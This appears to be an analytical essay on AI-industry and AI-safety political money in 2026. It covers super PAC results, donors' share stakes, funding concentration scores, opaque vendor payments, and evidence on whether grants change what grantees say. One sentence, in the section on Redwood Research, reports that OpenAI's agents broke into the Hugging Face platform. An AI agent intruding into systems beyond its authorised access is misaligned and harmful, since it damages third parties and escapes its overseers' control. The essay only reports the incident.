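After the election, a spokesman for the super PAC Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 that were expected to be competitive. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side, including most of the $64 million that crypto groups spent opposing Sherrod Brown, who won his race to return to the Senate.

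A committee can have an excellent record without influencing any votes. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who would each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and 10 who would each have an even chance. On average 43 of the 50 will win, so the committee can advertise an 86 percent success rate. White found that most of the races crypto and AI super PACs entered in 2026 were for safe seats, so AI groups could advertise a similar record.

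A committee can have a poor record even if its money helps, because committees that want to change results have to spend on close races, and sometimes on candidates who are behind. PaidForPolitics found that 44 percent of general-election money from all outside groups backed winners. Yet the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. Neither figure shows how much the money helped, because donors also choose candidates who already look strong.

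A better test is to compare a candidate with similar candidates who did not get the money. For Graham, this would mean checking whether she did worse than other Republicans on the South Carolina ballot, and whether the gap was larger in counties with planned data centers. If she did about as well as they did, neither the $4.8 million nor the nickname probably made much difference.

### What the money may have bought besides seats

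Kovacevich thinks that AI super PACs are partly trying to send politicians a message. Leading the Future wants legislators to know that it will attack anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input, and Public First wants them to know that they would have support for regulating it. Election results would not show this kind of influence if it kept legislators from introducing bills.

AI money can scare legislators only if they believe it can hurt them, and the events of 2026 gave them reason to doubt that. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state Senate. Brown is back in Washington. More than 50 organizations joined QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign that asks politicians to reject Leading the Future's support. Super PACs can't give to candidates, and candidates can't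 stop them from running advertisements, so rejecting that support has little direct effect. But if candidates start to fear the super PAC's help, its offers of support will also have less influence. Still, the $8 million spent against Bores might lead a legislator facing an expensive primary to work on something other than AI.

A committee can win goodwill more cheaply in safe seats. An incumbent who was always going to win doesn't need its $200,000, but she may remember who sent the money when the committee's lobbyist asks for a meeting. Leading the Future's network spent in 50 races, with $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. All of its attack spending so far has been against Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores.

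The advertisements make this goodwill harder for voters to notice. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often left out AI. One of Leading the Future's arms praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms did much the same with a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. A candidate who wins with this help knows what the people who paid for the advertisements want on AI, but hasn't learned from the election what her voters want. The complaint about unaccountable power applies here to both networks.

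Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes the broader claim that big donors tend to get the policies they paid for. It argues that AI companies' gifts to President Trump's inauguration had already given them influence over his administration, and that the companies then turned to Congress. The timing fits, but Trump may have favored fast AI development without the gifts. Congress is also a poor example so far, since it twice refused to limit state AI laws in 2025.

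The next Congress will offer a better test, because members will probably have to vote again on whether to override state laws. The best evidence of influence would be members who had opposed overriding state laws, received help from Leading the Future's network and then changed their votes, especially if similar members without such help did not change theirs. Counting how many of the group's candidates vote its way won't be enough, because it picks people who already agree with it, as Open Philanthropy did when it chose CSET, and most of them would probably have voted that way without its help.

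## Whether the donor stands to profit

People who reject the symmetry objection most often point to profit. Andreessen and Brockman could get richer if their campaign against state AI laws succeeds, while nobody at the Ford Foundation gets richer when AI Now embarrasses a technology company. If this is right, complaint 2 (that donors present self-interest as charity) applies much more strongly to one side than to the others.

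A donor has a financial stake in a law if it would raise or lower the value of what he owns or earns. That stake depends on his whole fortune, because someone with shares in two AI companies can gain on one and lose on the other. If a charity owns the shares instead, a higher price lets it give more away, but the donor can't spend the gain on himself.

### When a donation pays for itself

Take a hypothetical donor who owns $1 billion of shares in AI companies and expects a proposed law to cut their value by 5 percent. The law would cost him $50 million. He considers giving $12.5 million to a campaign against it, which is what Andreessen gave in 2025. The gift breaks even if it lowers the law's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, since a quarter of $50 million is $12.5 million. That is a lot to expect from one donation. The required drop is the donation divided by the expected loss,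 so it shrinks quickly as the stake grows:

| Donor's stake | Loss if the law passes | Drop in the law's chance that repays $12.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $12.5 million | 100 points |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 25 points |
| $5 billion | $250 million | 5 points |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | 1.25 points |

A selfish investor would also prefer that somebody else pay. Suppose four investors with $1 billion each give $12.5 million each, and together they lower the law's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. Each breaks even. But if one drops out and the effect shrinks by a quarter, he loses about $3 million in expected share value and saves $12.5 million. This counts slightly in favor of people like Andreessen, since many other investors would benefit from weaker AI laws and have given little or nothing.

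With the same numbers, a foundation that holds AI shares and funds critics of AI companies loses money on those shares if its grants succeed. Suppose its endowment includes $1 billion of AI shares, and $12.5 million of its grants raise the law's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. On average, the grants then reduce the value of its shares by $12.5 million, which brings their total cost to $25 million.

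### Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money, and its partners usually keep about a fifth of the profits. If Andreessen Horowitz's funds lost $50 million because of a law, the partners would lose about $10 million, plus any loss on their own money in the funds. Andreessen and Horowitz have given $50 million between them. For a 25-point drop to repay that through their share of profits alone, the firm's funds would need to hold about $20 billion of AI shares, which is a lot even for one of the largest venture firms, though not impossible.

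Brockman's case is simpler because he helps run OpenAI and owns part of it. The company was worth about half a trillion dollars when Leading the Future was raising its first money. Suppose he owned 1 percent. A law that cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent would then cost him $250 million, and the $25 million he and his wife gave would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the law passing by 10 percentage points.

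But 5 percent is probably far too high for a law like SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. If such a law cut OpenAI's value by 0.1 percent, Brockman's hypothetical loss would be $5 million, a fifth of what the couple gave. Self-interest explains the donations much better if the donors expect harsher laws later, or hope to scare legislators out of proposing them.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

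Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he pledged that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to deal with the safety and security of powerful AI. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that he and Tuna have since moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, which will reinvest the returns.

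If Moskovitz keeps the pledge, a law that helps Anthropic will give him more to donate but won't make him richer. That is still a real interest, though a different one from Brockman's. The pledge covers only his own shares. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was directing its AI strategy in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Their household had a great deal of money at stake when Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that money motivated anyone there.

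The rest of Moskovitz's fortune may give him the opposite incentive. If he still owns shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, the laws his grantees want could cost him money.

In September, Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, posted what he called an audit of its finances on X. He claimed that the couple's private foundation, Good Ventures, holds the Anthropic shares, and that they had grown from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of its portfolio. He described METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as "on Anthropic's payroll," arguing that it depends on this money and so can't risk damaging Anthropic.

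Growth on that scale is believable, because investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. But the conclusion is much too strong. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, the foundation already had $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the reported transfer, and had paid out $377 million for charity that year. It could have kept giving at that rate for 21 years without any Anthropic windfall. At the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give away in 2026, the same money would last only about four years, so a collapse in the share price would still force painful cuts. Good Ventures is also separate from Anthropic, even though it is a shareholder's foundation, so Anthropic can't cancel one of its grants because it dislikes a test result.

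Some rich people who fear AI buy shares in AI companies so they can give the proceeds to safety work. They expect the shares to rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will most need money. They also reason that a promising company would have found other investors anyway. The objection is that buying shares signals approval and may make it awkward to criticize the company later.

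### Pledges that rise and fall with Anthropic's shares

The financial stakes on the safety side are about to become much larger. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. An earlier Transformer article, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

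The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and their value depends on the share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and then slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' $112 billion would be worth about $75 billion. The difference of about $37 billion is more than five times the $7 billion that Coefficient has ever given away.

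Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety groups. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the two companies' rivalry. But if a lot of the money comes through Coefficient, people who work in AI safety will have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well, even if they own none.

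A donor's investments could put a grantee in an awkward position, as Redwood Research's work for OpenAI shows. In November 2025, Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donors had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help analyze how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. A harsh report would have hurt OpenAI and perhaps helped Anthropic, and OpenAI presumably knew this when it hired Redwood.

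So far the prospect of this money hasn't kept safety people from attacking Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including a former Anthropic researcher who had quit over safety. But the people most willing to criticize the company may be those who don't expect any of the money.

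### Omidyar and Ford

Omidyar's position is close to Moskovitz's. His network also bought Anthropic shares, for a similar stated purpose. If a group he funds wins a law that hurts Anthropic, those shares lose value. The Omidyar Network combines a charity with an investment company, so whether he could personally profit depends on which of them holds the shares. Reid Hoffman, the other large donor to the 2017 AI ethics fund, joined Microsoft's board that year and later defended Anthropic when Sacks accused it of regulatory capture, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. These two donors are therefore poor examples of a disinterested alternative to Moskovitz.

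The Ford Foundation is a better choice. Its $16 billion endowment almost certainly includes AI companies, since they make up so much of the stock market. Outsiders can't easily tell how much, because a foundation's tax return lists its investments but usually gives only the name of an outside fund, not what the fund holds. Large endowments keep much of their money in such funds, so a foundation can own part of an AI startup that it never chose.

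In 2017 the Ford Foundation committed up to $1 billion of its endowment over ten years to investments chosen for their social results as well as their returns, starting with affordable housing and financial services for poor people. That left roughly $15 billion in its ordinary portfolio. American law requires a foundation's managers to invest prudently and allows them to consider its mission, but it doesn't prevent the foundation from owning shares in a company its grantees attack.

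Suppose that a tenth of Ford's endowment, $1.6 billion, is in AI companies. A law that cut their value by 5 percent would cost Ford $80 million, or half a percent of its endowment. If Ford's $1.25 million grant to DAIR in 2025 raised the law's chance of passing by a full percentage point, which is a generous estimate for a small research institute, Ford would lose $800,000 on average, bringing the grant's expected cost to about $2 million. The grant would work against Ford's own investments, but the loss would be too small for anyone there to notice. The trustees who approve the grants wouldn't lose anything themselves.

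The OpenAI Foundation is at the other extreme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of its roughly $130 billion is a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, and quotes the nonprofit leader Orson Aguilar asking whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A law that cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost the foundation about $6.5 billion, or 130 times its first $50 million fund for community groups. No living founder receives the gains from the foundation's shares, but the foundation has a far stronger financial reason than Ford to avoid funding OpenAI's critics.

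### Does regulation favor established firms?

All of this assumes that regulation makes AI companies less valuable. Critics of the safety donors often argue that it can make them more valuable, because some costs of following a law are about the same for every company. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that on the license, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. If the startup gives up, the large company may gain more from the startup's customers than it spent on the license.

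Deborah Raji said of the licensing plan before the Senate in 2023 that only some companies could cope with it and that it would entrench existing monopolies, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely winners. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies that have vast resources, giving an advantage to startups building less dangerous systems. Many of the experts Politico consulted disagreed with him.

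Each of them may be right about a different law. Raji's argument works well against a license that everyone needs before training a capable model, but badly against SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold protects most startups, though a company just below it might hesitate to grow.

A law can also favor one large company over another. If Anthropic already publishes the safety plans that a law requires, most of the new cost falls on rivals that don't. Anthropic says it supported transparency laws in several states and that transparency is no longer enough. Its position fits Sacks's accusation that the company wants rules that hurt competitors, but also the simpler explanation that it wants everyone to do what it thinks is safe.

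The companies' record doesn't fit a simple profit motive. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to require licenses, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners". Brockman, OpenAI's president, now pays for a campaign against state AI laws. If regulation reliably enriched the largest AI companies, he would be spending $25 million against his own financial interest. Critics can say that Moskovitz wants AI laws because they help Anthropic, or that Brockman opposes them because they hurt OpenAI. To say both, they have to explain why the same laws would affect two such similar companies so differently.

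The donation calculation can't show whether Anthropic stands to profit. Its $40 million gift to Public First Action is about 0.004 percent of a $1 trillion valuation. Any law that raised the company's value by that percentage would repay the gift, but nobody can predict a law's effect on a share price that precisely.

### Belief and profit

Safety donors say they give because of their beliefs, and the dates support this. Open Philanthropy started its AI program in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz's shares in the company can't be why it began funding the subject. The shares could still affect which laws or companies its grantees are reluctant to criticize now.

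Accelerationists can say much the same about themselves. Andreessen objects to AI regulation partly because he distrusts government control of the technology. In a 2024 video that Sacks later recirculated, Andreessen called the Biden administration's push to centralize AI "absolutely horrifying", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. We would expect a venture capitalist who thinks AI will save lives and strengthen the country to invest in it, so his shares are weak evidence that he is insincere.

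But sincere investors still have a conflict of interest, because changing their minds would cost them money. If Andreessen decided that AI needs strict laws, he would have to work against his own firm's investments. A Ford trustee who decided that AI is harmless could stop funding DAIR without losing any money. Moskovitz could also stop funding safety groups without lowering the price of his foundation's shares, though he would have to admit he had spent a lot of money on a mistake.

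Donors are most convincing when they give against their own financial interest. OpenAI employees who own company shares and gave to Public First PAC have probably done this, since the laws they support are more likely to lower the value of those shares than to raise it. Ford does this too, though the cost is trivial.

### Bias without a profit

Critics of foundations think this comparison lets Ford off too easily. Donors can be biased by ideology, status or class without owning any relevant shares. Ford withdrew its $100,000 offer to INCITE! over a statement about Palestine, though none of its investments depended on that statement. Trustees of large foundations also tend to mix with executives, professors and other trustees, and may find a polite research institute easier to support than a group that wants to break up the companies their friends run.

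Donors in all three camps can gain or lose status depending on who turns out to be right. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety "look quite prescient". He has a good case after the events of 2026, but anyone who has spent ten years warning about a danger would be embarrassed to learn that it was small. Andreessen has a manifesto to defend, and foundations that promised $500 million to make AI serve the public would find it awkward to learn that it already did.

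Biases like these are real, but they are hard to measure and easy to allege against anyone. They are a good reason to deny that Ford is neutral, but they don't justify treating Ford and Brockman alike, because Brockman has shares to protect in addition to his own beliefs and reputation.

The criticism therefore applies equally to Moskovitz and Omidyar, who both fund critics of AI companies while their organizations hold Anthropic shares. It applies much less to Ford than to the people who pay for Leading the Future, so a reader who has to take somebody's word about what a state AI law would cost should discount the campaign's word more than AI Now's. In election spending, it applies to both sides again, because Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic, an AI company worth about a trillion dollars. Anthropic may be asking for laws that will cost it money, but a voter who sees a Public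 First advertisement has no more reason to assume so than to assume that Brockman is acting only for the country's benefit.

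## Concentration, disclosure and the effect of grants on what groups say

In 2023, Deborah Raji criticized the safety donors over who would profit from AI laws, and also because she thought the people they funded agreed with one another too much. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, she compared them with a loose alliance of civil rights and watchdog groups that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League. The alliance had just held a congressional briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said the effective altruists were better organized, shared an ideology and were therefore "much more coordinated".

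Concentrated funding matters to anyone who relies on experts, because ten groups that would have said the same thing even without the grants don't provide ten independent opinions. It also matters to the groups, since one with a single big funder risks losing much of its money if it annoys that funder. Ideology is hard to measure, but anyone with the grant records can calculate how much of a group's money comes from one source.

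### Measuring concentration

The usual way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the money and add up the squares. Economists call the result the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to see whether a few companies dominate a market. A group with one funder scores 1, and a group with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Squaring gives big funders extra weight, so a group that gets 90 percent of its money from one donor and 1 percent from each of ten others scores 0.81. Dividing 1 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal funders, which is two for a score of 0.5.

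CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the Georgetown think tank's donors by band, not exact amount. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $10 million, and its published grants come to about $102 million. Six donors, including Google's charitable arm, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, gave between $1 million and $10 million, and 23 gave less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records a grant of $2 million, and the foundation added $3 million in 2022 and $275,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied 89 percent of the money if all the other donors gave the least their bands allow, which gives CSET a concentration score of 0.80, and 62 percent if they all gave the most, which gives a score of 0.41.

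DAIR's published funding comes to about $8.8 million. MacArthur has given $2.25 million in all, and Ford has given $3.35 million since the launch. Ford, Kapor and Open Society also gave roughly $2.5 million together at the launch, but it is uncertain how much each contributed. An even split would give DAIR a concentration score of 0.31. The score could be as low as 0.25 if Ford gave hardly any of that money, or as high as 0.51 if it gave nearly all of it.

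Named donors gave Leading the Future's super PACs about $76 million, nearly all of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The amounts in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) give the campaign a concentration score of 0.27 if these four people are counted separately. That score makes the campaign look less dependent on any one donor than CSET is. But Andreessen and Horowitz run the same firm and the Brockmans are married, and counting each pair as one donor doubles the score to 0.54.

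| Organization | Largest funder's share | Score | Score if linked donors count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 62–89% (Open Philanthropy) | 0.41–0.80 | About the same |
| DAIR | 38–66% (Ford) | 0.25–0.51 | 0.56–0.96 |
| Leading the Future's super PACs | 33% each (Andreessen and Horowitz) | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The last figure for DAIR counts Ford, MacArthur and Kapor as one donor because all three belong to Humanity AI. This overstates how concentrated DAIR's funding is, since each foundation still chooses its own grants outside the pooled fund, and nearly all of DAIR's money came before the coalition existed. But ten foundations that pool their money and vote together on how to spend it are a single funder for most purposes.

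Most funders are neither fully independent of each other nor fully coordinated. One way to allow for this is to change a concentration score of *H* to *H* + *r*(1 − *H*), where *r* is 0 if the funders decide independently and 1 if they always decide alike. With an *r* of 0.5, ten equal funders score 0.55 instead of 0.1, which makes them equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Nobody seems to have estimated *r* for either camp. It is probably well above zero for the ethics foundations, because Ford and MacArthur have both funded DAIR, AI Now, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League. A researcher could estimate it by checking how much more often two foundations fund the same groups than they would by chance.

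Raji was probably right about money. CSET could score lower than DAIR only if CSET's smaller donors gave far more than the minimum for their bands and Ford supplied most of DAIR's shared launch money. The Center for AI Safety, which got over 90 percent of its funds from Open Philanthropy by Weiss-Blatt's count, would score at least 0.81. The comparison was more favorable to the ethics side in 2023 than it is now because that side's main foundations had not yet set up a joint fund.

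A group that relies on a few donors can also lose much of its income when one of them stops giving. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, a sum equal to a third of everything the super PACs' named donors had given. By contrast, Data & Society could lose its largest MacArthur grant and still have more than 90 percent of a typical year's income.

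### Did the donors make safety people think alike?

People in the safety camp seem to have agreed with each other before most of their funding arrived. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky's institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute produced most of the early influential articles on AI risk. A community then formed around the blog LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays, with its own vocabulary and rules for a good argument. Campos and Schiff think this culture partly explains the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Open Philanthropy later gave a lot of money to people from this community, which made it larger and more influential but did not create its opinions.

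There is also some evidence of coordination on policy. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed staff at the Omidyar Network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the Omidyar staff to keep the document and his name off the public internet. According to Politico, RAND's explanation was that the plan wasn't final. The donor behind the Omidyar Network is better known for funding the other camp, so if this was a safety network coordinating, it was also trying to recruit outsiders.

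The best data on how separate the two camps are come from research papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select the ones about safety or ethics, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two fields were nearly the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, far more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

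Safety researchers were slightly more likely than ethics researchers to collaborate within their own field, at 73.5 percent against 68.2. That fits Raji's description, but the order reverses when Roytburg and Miller link papers that share authors instead of linking authors who share papers. By that measure, ethics is more closed, at 61.6 percent against 46.5 for safety. So their data don't clearly show that either camp is more closed. The links between the camps are also fragile, since 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of them.

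The study didn't look at who paid for the research, so it can't explain why the fields are separate. Donors might keep them apart by funding only one kind of work. Graduate training might also do so, since a sociologist studying welfare algorithms and an engineer studying deceptive models would rarely need each other as co-authors. Many papers name their grants in the acknowledgments, so someone could check whether researchers with the same funder are more likely to work across the divide, after accounting for their departments and subjects.

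### What the public can see

Disclosure varies widely between kinds of money. Open Philanthropy's page for its $55 million grant to CSET gives the amount, the term, the reasons, the doubts and the name of the employee who investigated the grant. It also says that CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is unlikely to contain anything they seriously objected to. The Ford Foundation's page for its 2025 grant to DAIR is much shorter. It gives the amount, the dates and a few topics, but doesn't explain why Ford chose DAIR.

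Some recipients also publish information about their funding. Data & Society names its donors above $10,000 and posts its tax filings and audits on its website, although its 2022 list of funders includes an entry for "Anonymous". CSET has two anonymous donors, both of whom gave less than $200,000.

These records omit some of what outsiders would most like to know. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon fellows after the first $3 million, and Remco Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A public grant record is also little help to readers who don't know to look for it, such as those who read NBC's story on OpenAI's subpoenas before NBC added a mention of Tarbell.

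A super PAC has to disclose more about its donors than any of these groups do. Its filings list each large donor's name and employer, along with the date and amount of each gift, so anyone can calculate a concentration score. The public often sees nothing about the sources of 501(c)(4) money. Citation Needed's tracker lists only "Undisclosed" for Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. NOTUS could report a $5 million gift to the nonprofit in 2025 because it came from the Leading the Future super PAC, which had to list it. The public would not have known about a direct gift from Andreessen.

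The safety side uses the same kind of nonprofit. Axios reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, and the gift was public because Anthropic had chosen to announce it.

Secrecy about donors makes the concentration score for Leading the Future much less useful. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network says it has raised more than $140 million, about $64 million more than its super PACs' named donors have given. If all of the extra $64 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz, the whole network would score about 0.70, counting each pair as one donor. If it came from thousands of small donors, the score would be about 0.16. Some of it may also have been pledges that were never paid. The uncertainty for CSET comes from wide bands, whereas nearly half of the money Leading the Future announced has no public source.

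### Payments through two Delaware companies

Super PACs also have to report whom they pay, but the Leading the Future network has been much less open about this than about its super PAC donors. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge found in October 2026 that the network had sent more than $30 million, most of its expenses that year, through new Delaware companies. American Mission, the Republican arm, had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big, the Democratic arm, had reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, for a total of $38.7 million.

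The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center had complained to the Federal Election Commission in May, when the total was still about $10.5 million. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that both companies date from October 30, 2025, list Nevada mail centers as their addresses and have no websites. By the time of the complaint, each super PAC had sent its company more than 94 percent of what it had spent. The payments to Summit Ridge covered advertising, text messages, consulting, a website and banking fees. Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

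A campaign can hire one firm to run its advertising and let that firm hire others. The complaint depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern are real firms of this kind. Campaign Legal Center argues that if the two only pass money along, the super PACs must legally name the businesses that did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the group, suggested that some of those businesses may not want anyone to know they worked for the campaign.

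Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge, but it had earlier told *Wired* that its tactics were legal. Bot Mutiny notes that nothing so far proves anyone broke the law. In late October, the commission had too few members to act on the complaint, so it could not rule on it before the election.

The payments hide the names of vendors but not of donors, so it is just as easy to see that the Brockmans gave $25 million. Vendors' names can still be important, because a consultant shared by a super PAC and a candidate might suggest illegal coordination, and a vendor with ties to the people running the super PAC might be making money from its donors. Nobody has shown that either happened here. Public filings are also easy to misread. The complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, which appears to be the same $50 million counted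 twice.

### Evidence on whether funding changes what people say

A concentrated, secretive donor could still have no effect on what a grantee says. For AI, the best-known attempt to look for such an effect is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. It found that 19 of 33 AI ethics researchers (58 percent), all computer science professors at four elite universities, had received a grant or award from a big technology company at some point. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to classify. The share would be 39 percent if none of those 16 had taken company money, and 71 percent if all of them had. The data is also dated, since professors were included based on papers from 2015 to early 2020.

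In the same data, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind and whose funding was clear had taken company money, which is also 58 percent. So companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general, without favoring those who had written about ethics.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* also uses a broader measure, which adds company money for graduate study and any past job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting. By this measure, 32 of the 33 professors had ties to the industry. This makes an effect of those ties harder to detect, because only one professor without them is left for comparison. The Abdallas think that people gradually pick up their funders' ideas about ethics through repeated contact, and they don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with their figures.

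Medicine has far better evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that a product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard checks of their methods and looked better on blinding.

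This could be because a company tests a drug only when it already expects the drug to work, or because it compares the drug with a weak rival. The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Picking promising drugs can't easily explain that, because the results are already in when somebody writes the conclusion. It seems more likely that sponsors, or researchers who want to please them, describe the results too favorably.

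The drug industry's position most resembles that of an AI company paying for research on its own product, and is less like Ford's or even Open Philanthropy's. Reviewers could also count favorable results because thousands of drug trials address the same kind of question. Reports from AI think tanks seldom do. One may cover chip exports and the next hospital software, and it isn't obvious which results would favor the donor.

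Megan Ming Francis's study of the NAACP is closer to the case of the AI groups because it concerns an advocacy organization and a foundation. Her counts of what the NAACP's board discussed would not have been enough to show that funding changed its priorities. A federal bill against lynching had died in the Senate in 1922, so the NAACP's leaders might have turned to other issues anyway. Her case is much stronger because of the letters between the NAACP and the Garland Fund, in which the fund pressed for education while the NAACP wanted money for something else. But the study covers only one organization, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

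### Funders who choose groups that already agree

A donor can change public debate without changing any group's views. For example, ten think tanks might each publish one report a year on whether AI companies should need licenses, with five for licenses and five against. If a donor who wants licenses funds four of the five supporters, and each of those four then publishes three reports a year, the yearly total becomes 13 reports for licenses and five against. Every group still says what it believes, but a senator's aide who counts reports would think that experts now favor licenses by more than two to one.

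All four funded think tanks support licenses, compared with one of the six unfunded ones. A careless researcher could also misread this difference as proof that the donor bought opinions.

Most of the evidence about AI groups fits this pattern. Alstott sent out his licensing plan the same month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI risk, so the grant can hardly have persuaded him. A spokesperson for CSET told Politico that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. That may be entirely true, since its first director already agreed with the donor about a great deal. Gebru had likewise made her views on big technology companies very clear before Ford and MacArthur helped her start DAIR.

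The Horizon fellowship may be another case. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening fellows for their beliefs, but Politico found a 2022 document saying the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. A criterion of shared interests is weaker than a test of belief, but it would tend to attract people who already agreed with the funder.

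Tobacco companies used selection on a large scale. They set up a council that by 1986 had spent more than $130 million on research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* describes how the people in charge, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. A scientist who sincerely wondered whether pet birds caused lung cancer could take the money and publish honest results that still served the industry.

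A grant can also change a group's agenda in a way the group welcomes. Hewlett's first grant to CSET, $2 million over two years, was for a new team on AI and cybersecurity. CSET may well have suggested the idea, but without the grant its researchers might have worked on something else. Open Philanthropy's general support leaves them more choice.

### How to tell choosing from changing

The simplest way to test whether grants change what groups say is to follow the same groups before and after a grant, alongside similar groups that didn't get one. Suppose 10 percent of a safety group's reports mention human extinction before its first large grant and 30 percent do afterwards. If the figure at similar groups without the grant rose from 10 to 25 percent over the same years, perhaps because ChatGPT had come out, the grant explains at most 5 points of the 20-point rise.

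CSET and DAIR are poor subjects for this test because large grants paid for their launch, so there is no earlier work to compare. Data & Society would be better, because Microsoft stopped funding it in 2017. If the money had softened the institute's work, its reports should have become more critical of Microsoft after that, relative to its reports on companies that hadn't funded it, such as Amazon. AI Now could provide a similar test, because it used to take money from technology companies and now refuses it.

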